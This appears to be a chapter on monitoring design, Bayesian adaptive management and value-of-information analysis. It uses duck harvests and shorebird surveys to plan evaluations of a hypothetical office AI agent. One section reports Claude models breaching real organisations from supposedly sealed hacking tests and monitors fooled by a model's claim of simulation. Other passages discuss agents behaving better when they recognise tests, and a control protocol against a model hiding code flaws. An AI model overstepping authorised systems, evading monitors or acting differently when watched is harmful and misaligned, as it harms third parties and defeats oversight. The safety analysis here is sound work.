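They imagine a manager with a total budget $B$, who spends $v$ on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance. Either programme may help solve a known problem, which brings a reward $R$. Either may also reveal an unforeseen threat in time to avert it. Such threats arise with probability $f$ and cost $C$ if nobody detects them. The expected net benefit is

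$$V(v) = R\,[1-(1-q_1(v))(1-q_2(B-v))] - fC\,(1-p_1(v))(1-p_2(B-v))$$

Here targeted monitoring has a chance $q_1$ of helping solve the known problem and a chance $p_1$ of detecting an unforeseen threat. For surveillance, these chances are $q_2$ and $p_2$. All four depend on how much the manager spends. The first half of the formula is the reward multiplied by the chance that at least one programme earns it. The second half is the expected loss from a threat that both programmes miss.

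Wintle and colleagues assume that targeted monitoring is at least as good at solving the known problem. It then makes sense to spend the whole budget on surveillance, rather than the whole budget on targeted monitoring, only if

$$p_2 - p_1 > \frac{R}{fC}\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

Surveillance is worth investing in only if it is more likely than targeted monitoring to discover or confirm something unforeseen, and if that discovery is worth substantially more than better management of the known problem. For example, suppose targeted monitoring has a 60-percentage-point advantage on the known problem, and the reward for solving it is half the expected loss from an unforeseen threat. Surveillance would then need an advantage of at least 30 percentage points in detecting the threat.

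Most managers could also split the money between targeted monitoring and surveillance. In an invented example, Wintle and colleagues consider a threatened insect with about 200 colonies and a monitoring budget of $100,000. Solving the known problem would add 10 colonies. An unforeseen disaster would destroy 100, but has a 1% chance of happening. If the manager has to choose one programme, targeted monitoring is much better, with an expected gain of 7.0 colonies against 2.05 for surveillance. If the manager can split the budget, the best plan puts 57% into targeted monitoring and the rest into surveillance. With a budget below about $70,000, everything should go to targeted monitoring.

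Splitting the budget makes sense because spending more than about $60,000 on targeted monitoring hardly improves the manager's chances, so the remaining money does more good on surveillance. Very little of that good comes from catching surprises. The example's figures imply that surveillance detects the unforeseen disaster at most 5% of the time, which is worth 0.05 of a colony, but that it is worth up to 0.6 of a colony as a second chance to solve the known problem when targeted monitoring fails. The example therefore supports using more than one method more strongly than it supports monitoring for surprises.

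Their real cases are more persuasive. In Tasmania, surveyors had counted mammals by spotlight along roads since 1975, partly to monitor threatened species. When an infectious tumour disease spread among Tasmanian devils, researchers used these counts to link the disease to a fall in the population. They could respond without waiting for a separate study, for which uninfected animals would have been hard to find for comparison.

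Property owners in the eastern United States were the first to report what became known as white-nose syndrome, a disease that was devastating bats. An existing survey of threatened bat species, which also counted other bats, then quickly confirmed that the reports were serious by showing how far and how fast the population had fallen.

Targeted research has also proved useful in unexpected ways. A study of how felling and herbicides affected nutrients in an American forest later helped link sulphur emissions to acid rain. Wintle and colleagues accept that cases like these don't prove the worth of surveillance, because they chose ones where old data turned out to be useful. A fair test would also count the surveys that never helped anyone.

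The formula's most important inputs have to be estimated separately. Wintle and colleagues think managers could estimate how often costly surprises occur, to within a factor of ten, from how often they have had to pay for emergencies in the past. They could estimate a rough range for the cost in a similar way. The chance that a given programme will detect a surprise is much harder to estimate, because the usual calculations of statistical power need a stated hypothesis. Disease records sometimes help, since they show how long past outbreaks went unnoticed and how much was spent on looking. Wintle and colleagues found no programme that had spelled out this reasoning before investing in surveillance. They suggest using the formula mainly as a checklist, or to work out how large a potential loss would have to be to justify surveillance.

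For AI, that last use is open to abuse, because anyone can justify any amount of surveillance by assuming a large enough disaster. The first condition helps prevent this, since it requires that the proposed monitoring also have a realistic chance of revealing the disaster.

### Benchmark sweeps and stated predictions

A developer that runs a new AI model through 40 benchmarks and looks for anything odd is doing surveillance. If the developer tests each score for a significant change at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% when nothing has changed. People can easily come up with an explanation for an odd score afterwards. Nichols and Williams make the same complaint about old wildlife records, where many hypotheses can fit any series of numbers.

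A sweep is also a poor way to look for surprises. It covers many subjects, but each test normally records only what its designers decided to score. In Wintle and colleagues' terms, its $p_2$ would be low however many benchmarks it included. Complete records of what an AI system did in each test are more likely to contain something unexpected.

The office agent's developer could instead first state what it predicts under hypothesis A and under each of the two explanations of hypothesis B. It plans to read 200 real tasks and count the openings. It will then give the agent 200 openings taken from real tasks, with any sign of a test removed, and count how often the agent acts on them.

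| Explanation | Expected openings in 200 real tasks | Expected unauthorised actions on 200 realistic openings |
|---|---|---|
| A: same rate as in testing | 2 | 2 |
| B: more openings in real tasks | 20 | 2 |
| B: agent behaves better when it recognises a test | 2 | 20 |

Each row predicts a different pair of results, so the developer can exclude at least one explanation whatever it finds, as long as one of the three is roughly right. This approach needs 400 observations, while noticing a significant rise in incidents would take about 3,000 tasks. Each observation takes more work, since someone has to judge what counts as an opening. The agent might also recognise the realistic openings as a test, which would make the second column misleading.

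Researchers in medicine and psychology often go further and *preregister* their studies, which means filing a dated record of their hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis before they collect any data. For the office agent, the record would include the table above, the rule for counting an opening and the number of tasks. Without such a record, a developer could keep adjusting the prompts until the agent behaved well and report only the last attempt. AI tests are quick and cheap to repeat, so even honest teams can be tempted to do this. A developer that preregisters can still report unexpected results, but readers can tell which results were predicted and which are ideas that still need testing.

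None of this would reveal that the agent had started copying customers' passwords to an outside server. The developer would have to come across that in its records or hear about it from someone else.

### Searching old records for a new question

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a discovery of this kind. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the stored records of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

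The search covered 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found that Claude had breached three organisations across six runs. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

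As with the bat disease, an outside report supplied the hypothesis, and existing records confirmed it far sooner than a new study could have. Both sides of the ecologists' argument could cite this case. Anthropic ran the tests to measure hacking ability and design safeguards, so the discovery was a by-product of targeted work, as with the pintails. But the search was possible only because the company had kept full transcripts, including details that had nothing to do with the score. Claude's task in these tests was to find a hidden piece of information, and a record of whether it succeeded would not have shown whose computers it had searched.

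The records had also gone unread for months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, the firm whose test environments were involved, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped. Occasional spot checks would probably not have been enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Stored records can be searched later, but someone needs a reason to search them or a way to read them all.

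Even a search with a clear question can miss things. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

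Using an AI model to read the records brings its own risk. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the incident with the malicious package. The model being monitored, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

After the search found the incidents, Anthropic ran experiments to explain them. In July it had said that Claude attacked real targets because it took them to be part of the exercise. If so, clearer signs that it was on the real internet should have stopped the attack, whereas a reckless model would have continued despite them. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew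 its earlier explanation and now describes the behaviour as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7, an older model involved in another of the incidents, responded differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the task. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearly stating which systems were in scope might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, while the Mythos 5 result is a stronger reason to rely on sealed environments.

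Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, but it found that adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This fits Nichols and Williams's point that a remedy can be available before anyone understands the cause. The evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

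Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems, but it has now added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, and thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

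## Updating rival predictions through adaptive management

The office agent's developer starts with equal confidence in its two hypotheses. After seeing results from real use, the developer has to work out how much to shift its confidence from one to the other, and whether that shift should change what it does next. *Adaptive management* is a method of repeating both steps each time the same kind of decision has to be made.

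### Where the method came from

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). At the time, an environmental assessment was usually a single study done before a dam or mine was built. Holling thought even a good study's predictions would often be wrong, because ecosystems can respond unexpectedly. He wanted managers to keep learning after a project began and to choose policies that could withstand surprises.

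Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who had worked with Holling, developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). He pointed out that each harvest also gives managers information about the stock. If a fishery takes the same moderate catch every year, its managers may never find out whether the stock could support a larger one.

An adaptive programme has five elements. One of them is a *credibility weight* for each hypothesis, meaning the probability that managers currently give it.

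| Element | Duck hunting in the United States | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The largest harvest that can continue over the long term | Useful work with few lasting errors |
| Possible actions | A closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season | A limited or a wide release |
| Rival hypotheses | Four accounts of how ducks survive and breed | Hypotheses A and B |
| Credibility weights | 0.25 each at the start | 0.5 each at the start |
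| Monitoring | Aerial counts, leg bands and hunter surveys | A count of unauthorised actions in real tasks |

One cycle goes as follows:

1. Managers choose the action that looks best, given the objective, the current state of the system and the current credibility weights.
2. They work out what each hypothesis predicts will happen after that action.
3. They monitor what does happen.
4. They raise the weights of the hypotheses that predicted well and lower the others, then choose again.

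The second step distinguishes adaptive management from ordinary trial and error. A manager who changes approach after a disappointing outcome is also adapting, but has no record of which explanation the outcome contradicted.

### The update rule

The fourth step uses Bayes' theorem. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ before the result, its new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i \, L_i}{\sum_j w_j \, L_j}$$

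where $L_i$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting this result if hypothesis $i$ is true. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses, so the new weights add up to 1.

Suppose the office agent's developer chooses the limited release and counts unauthorised actions over the first 5,000 tasks. Hypothesis A (1 in 10,000 tasks) predicts 0.5 of them on average, and hypothesis B (1 in 1,000) predicts 5. If the incidents are independent of each other, the chance of seeing exactly $k$ when the average is $\lambda$ follows the Poisson distribution:

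$$P(k \mid \lambda) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

| Unauthorised actions | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.034 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.140 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.175 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With no incidents, the developer can be fairly confident in A, and with three it should be fairly confident in B. Two incidents would leave the question open, because the chance of that result is about the same under both hypotheses, at only about 8%. The developer could then extend the limited release.

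Tasks that go well also count as evidence. Each incident divides the odds on A by ten, while every 1,000 tasks multiply them by about 2.5. One incident in the first 1,000 tasks therefore favours B, but if it is still the only one after 5,000, the evidence favours A by nine to one.

The calculation assumes that users report every unauthorised action. If they report only half, the expected counts fall to 0.25 and 2.5. Two reported incidents would then raise B to 0.91 instead of leaving the question open, so a developer that ignored under-reporting would be too optimistic. Incidents may also cluster. One customer with a badly organised shared folder could cause three in an afternoon, and the Poisson formula would count them as three independent incidents.

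Credibility weights also show only how credible each hypothesis is compared with its rivals. If the developer counted 20 incidents, the rule would give B a weight of almost exactly 1, even though the chance of seeing 20 or more under B is less than one in a million. The sensible conclusion would be that both hypotheses are wrong, so someone has to check whether the leading hypothesis fits the data, in addition to comparing weights.

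### Thirty years of mallards

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck hunting seasons since 1995. The programme grew out of a long dispute about whether hunting reduces the number of ducks alive the following spring. If hunting deaths are *additive*, they come on top of the deaths from disease, predators and cold. If they are *compensatory*, fewer ducks die of other causes, so up to some limit hunting does not change how many survive the year.

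Ducks raise fewer young per adult when more of them compete for space, and a second dispute was whether this effect is strong or weak. Combining the two disputes gives four hypotheses about mallards in the middle of the continent. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021) starts all four with equal weights in 1995. They lead to quite different policies. If deaths are compensatory, a liberal season is best whatever the size of the population, because hunters don't take enough ducks to affect its size. If deaths are additive and the breeding effect is weak, the best policy is the most cautious of the four, because the population recovers slowly.

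The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service aims to maximise the total mallard harvest over the long term, which requires keeping a healthy population. For years it also gave a harvest less value if it expected the population to end up below a goal, most recently 8.5 million mallards. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) no longer includes that goal in the objective.

The Service chooses from a short list of packages. There were three in 1995, plus the option of closing the season. It added a "very restrictive" package in 1997 and dropped it in 2003, partly because the expected harvest rate hardly differed from that of the restrictive one. The current options for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four administrative regions based on migration routes, are these:

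| Option | Season length | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share of adult male mallards shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% (mostly in Canada) |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% |

Every spring, crews count ducks and ponds from the air. Ponds matter because mallards breed better in wet years. An optimisation program then works out the best package for every combination of duck and pond numbers, and the Service publishes the results as a table. In 2024 the survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, and the table prescribed a liberal season for 2025. With 5 million ponds, the prescription would have changed as mallard numbers fell, to moderate at 5 million, restrictive at 4.75 million and closed at 4 million.

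The Service originally made its decision between the spring survey and the autumn season. It now decides a year ahead, so the 2024 count informed the 2025 season. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) is likewise intended for the 2027–28 season. The optimisation had to change to allow for this delay, and the best package now depends partly on which one was in force the year before.

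The Service also uses the count to update the credibility weights, by comparing it with what each hypothesis had predicted. Nobody surveyed these mallards in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic. The Service could still set a season using its own predictions in place of counts, but it could not update the weights without a count to compare the predictions with.

### How far the data separated the hypotheses

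The last published weights use surveys from 1996 to 2019. They put more than 99% on a weak breeding effect, which nearly settles that dispute within this set of hypotheses. Additive mortality has 72% and compensatory mortality 28%. The programme began largely because of the dispute about hunting deaths, and 24 years of predictions and counts moved the odds from even to about 2.6 to 1 in favour of additive mortality. The office agent's developer would get nearly as much evidence for hypothesis A from 1,000 tasks without an incident.

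No newer weights exist because in 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced the four hypotheses with a single set of equations that allows any degree of compensation. The Service re-estimates the parameters each year, so it no longer has to choose between extremes when the truth may lie between them. The equations also combine counts, leg-band returns and age ratios in one calculation. In the Service's 2024 estimates, the parameter for the effect of hunting on survival is clearly above zero for both sexes, which is hard to reconcile with full compensation.

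The two disputes probably differed largely because of what varied. Mallard numbers ranged from about 6 million to 12 million, and the breeding hypotheses' predictions differ most when numbers are high. With 11 million mallards and 4 million ponds, the original equations predict roughly 0.74 young females per adult female under the weak effect and 0.45 under the strong one. Wet and dry years produced much of the variation that tested these predictions.

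Hunting pressure varied much less. Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says that liberal seasons have been in place since 1995. The compensatory equations predict that about 65% of adult males survive the year under a liberal season, a restrictive season or no hunting at all. The additive equations predict about 68% under a liberal season, 74% under a restrictive one and 79% with no hunting. The small difference under a liberal season is hard to detect in a population forecast with a typical error of 17%. The Service has therefore spent three decades collecting data under the conditions where the two hypotheses are hardest to tell apart.

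The weights also depended on how the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service wrote the equations. *AHM for Mid-continent Mallards, 2002 Revisions* (2002) reports much less evidence for additive deaths and for a strong breeding effect under the revised protocol than under the old one. The new protocol also called for liberal seasons less often. By 2008, the Service's *2008 AHM Report* (2008) gave 62% of the weight to additive deaths and 85% to a weak breeding effect. Someone who read only one year's weights could easily have thought they were more settled than they were.

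In 1999 all four hypotheses underestimated the increase in the population, which suggested to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service that they all lacked some important factor. This is a milder form of the problem of the 20 incidents. The Service also warns that an equation can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it is meant to represent.

The programme has still given federal and state officials an agreed way to set hunting seasons from duck counts. However, the season has been liberal every year, so the shift in weights has not visibly changed the choice of package. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group that many hunters support, expects liberal seasons in all four flyways again in 2027–28, according to its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*. The scientists it cites think that water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than current levels of hunting. If they are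 right, liberal seasons may have been the correct choice, but there is little direct evidence so far of what a stricter season would have achieved.

### Choosing actions partly in order to learn

In *passive* adaptive management, managers take the action that looks best on current evidence and learn what they can from the result. In *active* adaptive management, they choose an action partly for what they will learn from it. The mallard programme has been mostly passive. An active version might have closed or restricted the season in only some regions for a few years while mallard numbers were high. Managers would have learnt much more about mallard deaths from hunting, but hunters would have lost a large part of several seasons.

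The active approach makes sense when the information will improve enough later decisions to outweigh the disadvantage of taking a less attractive action now. The calculation is difficult because managers have to consider how each possible result would change their weights, what they would do next, and what they would learn from that. They also need an objective that counts future benefits. A developer that cares only about this quarter's revenue would never give up any of it to learn.

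The mallard programme also shows how hard it is to learn from a change without a proper experiment. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service let moderate and liberal hunting seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. An earlier analysis had suggested that this would raise the share of mallards shot by about 15%. The latest estimate is about 4%, but it is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The Service strongly cautions that a reliable answer would require comparison groups and random assignment.

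### Staged release as an experiment

A developer that releases a system in stages can treat the release as active adaptive management, choosing the size of each stage and who takes part to help test the rival hypotheses.

For the office agent, a wide release might cover a million tasks in its first month, leading to about 100 unauthorised actions under hypothesis A and 1,000 under hypothesis B. The limited release of 5,000 tasks would lead to only about 5 under B, and it would usually distinguish the two hypotheses. There is a 91% chance of seeing no more than one incident if A is true, and an 88% chance of at least three if B is true. During the limited release, the developer gives up some revenue, and customers outside the first group have to wait longer for the agent.

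The first customers to get a new product are often volunteers who like trying new software. They may write clearer instructions than most people, or give the agent harder work. If the rate of unauthorised actions rises in the second stage, the developer won't know whether the new customers or a change in the agent caused it. It could avoid this by using a lottery to decide which of the customers who want the agent get it first. It could also measure how often the customers still waiting delete the wrong file or message the wrong person without an agent.

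A comparison needs far more data when the expected difference is small. Suppose hypothesis B is true and the developer wants to know whether a confirmation prompt halves the rate. It could give the prompt to a random half of its customers, but it would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The 5,000-task release is large enough because the rates predicted by the two hypotheses differ by a factor of ten. For smaller differences, the test with realistic openings would need far fewer observations.

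This kind of experiment requires the ability to stop, which rules out publishing the model's weights. Stopping access to a hosted service still does not reverse every harm. A deleted file may be recoverable for a few days, but a confidential message cannot be made secret again once the wrong person has read it. Each stage should also last long enough for people to notice the harm. If customers typically take a month to notice a missing file, two weeks without complaints are only weak evidence that no files were lost.

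**Harm done while learning.** Those first incidents may harm people who never agreed to take part, such as a client whose medical details go to a stranger. The developer could leave hospitals and law firms out of the first stage, or give early customers more time to undo mistakes. Both changes reduce the harm but also make the stage less informative. A good result among small retailers, for example, is weak evidence about hospitals. For harms that are severe and permanent, even one expected incident could be too many, and the developer would have to rely on evidence from sealed tests.

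Unlike mallards, which do not change their behaviour when they are counted, an AI model that can recognise a test might also recognise a closely watched early release and behave better during it. This would raise the weight of hypothesis A for the wrong reason, and the rate of bad behaviour could increase once the developer relaxed its monitoring. Keeping the instructions, tools and visible logging the same from one stage to the next would make this less likely.

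### Whether anything accumulates when the system keeps changing

The mallards of 2024 are much like those of 1995, so each year's count adds evidence about the same animal. But AI developers replace their models every few months. On this view, the developer finishes its careful release just as a new agent arrives with different abilities and faults, and has to start updating again from 0.5.

Wildlife managers have a milder version of the same problem. The Service added birds from the Great Lakes to its mallard population in 1997 and removed those from Alaska in 2008. The climate and the habitat are changing too. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024), representatives of the Atlantic Flyway complain that "we seem to be chasing that change" while the money for surveys shrinks. They doubt that the programme's forecasts are realistic even 30 years out, although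 its calculations assume an endless future. Runge and Ashander (2023) developed a prototype tool that optimises hunting rules while allowing for changes in the system over time. They recommend more research on the approach, including for programmes that don't survey every year.

Re-estimating the parameters each year, as the Service now does, helps to track gradual change. A new AI model can be a much more abrupt change, so the better reply to the objection is to test hypotheses that could remain useful when the model changes. The hypothesis "This agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks" loses most of its value when the developer retires that agent. "Our tests understate the rate in real use by a factor of ten" is about the developer's tests and customers, which may well outlast several agents. Hypotheses A and B can be read either as claims about one agent or as claims about the developer's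 tests and customers.

Suppose three incidents have raised hypothesis B to 0.92, and the developer then tests a new agent. The new agent's tested rate is 1 in 20,000 tasks. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the old relationship between tests and use still holds, and otherwise has no idea, its starting weight for a tenfold gap is

$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

Because the developer has kept part of what it learnt, it should expect a rate in use nearer 1 in 2,000 than 1 in 20,000. It can plan a larger first stage because both rates are lower. If several agents in a row show the same gap between testing and use, the developer would have good reason to discount its test results by default, or to fix the tests.

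This reply has limits. The relationship between test results and behaviour in use can change, especially if newer AI models are better at recognising tests. In Anthropic's experiments, an explanation that fitted Claude Opus 4.7 would have been misleading for Claude Mythos 5. The developer also has to keep some tests unchanged from one agent to the next, or it cannot tell whether the gap changed because of the agent or the test. Each cycle also has to finish before the product changes too much. A yearly cycle like the mallard programme's would be far too slow for Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent, whose scores were out of date in about five weeks.

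### Proposals for AI

Some proposals for AI share the general outlook of adaptive management but not its calculations. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue that rules for generative AI should develop alongside the technology, and they describe what governments, companies and others would each do. They also acknowledge risks such as regulatory uncertainty and capture by industry. Their conceptual framework gives reasons to revisit decisions, but no tested procedure for deciding how much a particular result should change them.

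*Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats* (Wen et al., 2024) describes a system much closer to the mallard programme. It is designed for an AI model that might be trying to do harm through many small actions, none of which would be conclusive evidence on its own. After each action, the system updates its estimate of the probability that the model is trustworthy. It then uses that estimate to choose between safer and riskier ways of handling the next task, for instance by relying more on a weaker model that people trust.

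The researchers tested this on programming tasks in which a red team tried to get the untrusted model's code accepted with hidden flaws. At the same level of usefulness, the adaptive system let through about 80% fewer flawed programs than fixed strategies did. The deployment was simulated, so the researchers knew which programs contained flaws and could score every decision. In real use, a developer would often learn of a flaw months later or not at all, and the quality of the monitoring would limit the accuracy of the running probability.

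## The value of information in choosing evaluations

The office agent's developer knows how a count of unauthorised actions should change its confidence in hypotheses A and B. It also has to decide whether the count is worth collecting. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) shows how to calculate the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. The developer can then compare this value with the cost of the test.

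### The two formulas

Suppose a developer must choose an action $a$ without knowing which hypothesis $\theta$ is true, and let $U(a,\theta)$ be the payoff from that action under that hypothesis. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the payoff the developer could expect if it learnt the truth before choosing. The second is the expected payoff of the action that looks best now. No real test gives certainty, so the EVPI is an upper limit on a test's value. If a test costs more than that, the developer should not run it for this decision.

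The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) applies to a particular test with possible results $x$:

$$\text{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid x}\left[U(a,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

To calculate it, the developer considers each possible result, updates its credibility weights and picks the action that would then be best. It then averages the payoffs from these actions, weighting each by how likely the result is.

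An evaluation that fails the two-results test has an EVSI of zero. If the same action is best after every result, its expected value, averaged over the possible results, equals its expected value before the evaluation.

Both formulas assume that someone will take the best action once the result is known. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the same calculation to explanations of AI output and treats the answer as an upper limit on what a real user could gain.

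### What the office agent's trial is worth

The invented payoffs below are in arbitrary units and cover the period after the trial.

| Action | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true | Expected payoff at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 100 | −150 | −25 |
| Limited release | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At even odds, the limited release has the higher expected payoff. If the developer could learn whether A or B holds before choosing, it would release widely under A and keep the release limited under B, for an expected payoff of 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 40, the gain over choosing the limited release without it.

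For the trial of 5,000 tasks, hypotheses A and B again predict averages of 0.5 and 5 unauthorised actions. Compared with a limited release, a wide release gains 80 if A is true and loses 170 if B is true. Starting from even odds, the developer should release widely only if the result is more than 170/80, or 2.125, times as likely under A as under B. For $k$ incidents, that ratio is

$$\frac{P(k \mid 0.5)}{P(k \mid 5)} = e^{4.5} \times 0.1^k$$

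The ratio is about 90 with no incidents, 9 with one and 0.9 with two. The best rule is therefore to release widely after at most one incident. The developer would wrongly release in about 4% of cases under B and wrongly hold back in about 9% of cases under A. The trial's value, before its cost, is

$$0.5 \times 0.910 \times 80 - 0.5 \times 0.040 \times 170 \approx 33$$

The same calculation can help to choose the size of the trial.

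| Tasks in the trial | Release widely after | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Never | 0 |
| 1,000 | No incidents | 5 |
| 2,000 | No incidents | 21 |
| 5,000 | At most one | 33 |
| 10,000 | At most three | 38 |

A trial of fewer than about 840 tasks has no value, because even a perfect record would not justify a wide release. Above that size, the value rises quickly and then levels off. If every 1,000 tasks cost 2 units in staff time and delayed revenue, the 5,000-task trial would have the highest net value of these options, at 23.

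Now suppose a wide release under hypothesis B would do much more damage, with a payoff of −8,000 instead of −150. After a trial without incidents, B would still have a weight of about 1.1%, and the expected payoff of a wide release would be only 11. The developer would therefore keep the release limited whatever the trial showed, so the 5,000-task trial would have no value.

Perfect information would still be worth 40, so the developer has reason to look for stronger evidence. A trial of 10,000 tasks would be worth about 27, because the developer could safely release widely if it produced at most one incident. However, if B were true, the trial would expose the first customers to about ten unauthorised actions, and the calculation would have to include the harm from those actions.

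### Research planning in health care

Health economists use these formulas to decide which medical studies to fund and how large to make them. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), Karl Claxton argued for separating two decisions that people often combine. A health service should choose the treatment with the best expected net benefit now, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. It should then consider the remaining uncertainty when deciding whether to pay for more research.

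Analysts usually calculate the value of information per patient and multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment could change. A modest uncertainty about a common disease can therefore justify a larger study than a serious uncertainty about a rare one. Patients treated before the results arrive cannot benefit from them, so if a treatment will be in use for ten years and the study takes five, the study may lose half its value or more.

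Resolving one uncertainty may be worth much more than resolving another. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024), a guide to software for these calculations, gives an example in which a new treatment's net benefit is its effects minus its costs, and the costs are twice as uncertain as the effects. Perfect information about both is worth 0.48 units. Learning only the costs is worth 0.39, and learning only the effects is worth 0.08. Ten observations of the effects would capture about 90% of that 0.08, so increasing the number to 1,000 would add almost nothing. Researchers could therefore run an excellent study of the effects and still not resolve the more important uncertainty about costs.

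### Choosing how to monitor a shorebird

The western snowy plover is a threatened shorebird on the Pacific coast of the United States. In Oregon, its numbers rose from 28 adults in 1992 to more than 500 in recent years, and monitoring teams no longer had the resources to count every bird and nest. *Using Decision Science for Monitoring Threatened Western Snowy Plovers to Inform Recovery* (Marcot, Lyons and colleagues, 2021) compared nine monitoring alternatives.

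Eight plover experts scored each strategy against six objectives. These included cost and accurate estimates of the adult population and the number of surviving chicks. Both figures affect whether the species can come off the threatened list. The experts scored independently, discussed their reasons and then scored again, without having to reach a consensus.

Three of the nine strategies were poor choices because others offered at least as much for the same or less money. The best of the other six depended on what the decision-maker cared about. With equal weight on all six objectives, a risk-neutral decision-maker would choose the most expensive strategy, which relied on marked birds, while a cautious one would choose a cheaper strategy called "Varied Population Sizes". That strategy remained the cautious choice as long as cost had between about 15% and 45% of the total weight, so managers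 would not have to agree on an exact weight.

This study applied decision analysis to monitoring but did not calculate the value of information. Marcot and colleagues gave points for accuracy without estimating how often better data would prevent a wrong decision about the plover's status. If two strategies would nearly always lead to the same decision, the more accurate one might score higher but would rarely change the decision. To calculate the value of information, the wildlife agency would have needed to estimate the probability and consequences of taking the species off the list too early or too late.

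Attitudes to risk also complicate the formulas. USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026) describes research by Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen, who criticise the common practice of ranking tests by how much they raise expected utility. They would instead rank tests by the most an organisation should be willing to pay for each one. The two measures agree when every unit of payoff counts equally, as in the office agent example, but can rank tests differently for a risk-averse organisation.

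### Applications to AI evaluations

Recent work has begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly with invented data or in simulations. Srivastava (2026) uses both formulas in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* to decide which trials of AI systems a company should fund. In one invented example, the proposed system is an agent that issues customer refunds by itself, up to a limit. Perfect information about whether to expand its use would be worth $88,629, but a live pilot would cost $200,000, so the company can reject the pilot without estimating how much it would learn.

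A second refund agent would act only after human approval. Its pilot would cost $140,000 and appears to be worth $335,104, but the company's risk rules would forbid the proposed expansion whatever the pilot found. Srivastava therefore rejects the figure as a reason to fund the pilot and recommends redesigning the proposal first. Someone who relied on the EVSI without checking which actions were available would have paid for a pilot that couldn't lead to the expansion.

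A company can sometimes tell, without assigning any probabilities, that further tests would not change its decision. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, consider a company that must choose an AI model for each kind of work within a fixed budget. They find the best assignment on current estimates, then change the estimates to be as unfavourable to that assignment as the evidence allows. If the original assignment is still the best, the company can stop testing. Otherwise, it should test the AI models and tasks on which the original assignment and the new best one differ.

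With realistic measurement error, this check settled only 1 of 210 cases. The recorded scores were an imperfect substitute for the outcomes the company cared about, and scoring more responses the same way would not correct that. The company might gain more from a better scoring method than from a larger test.

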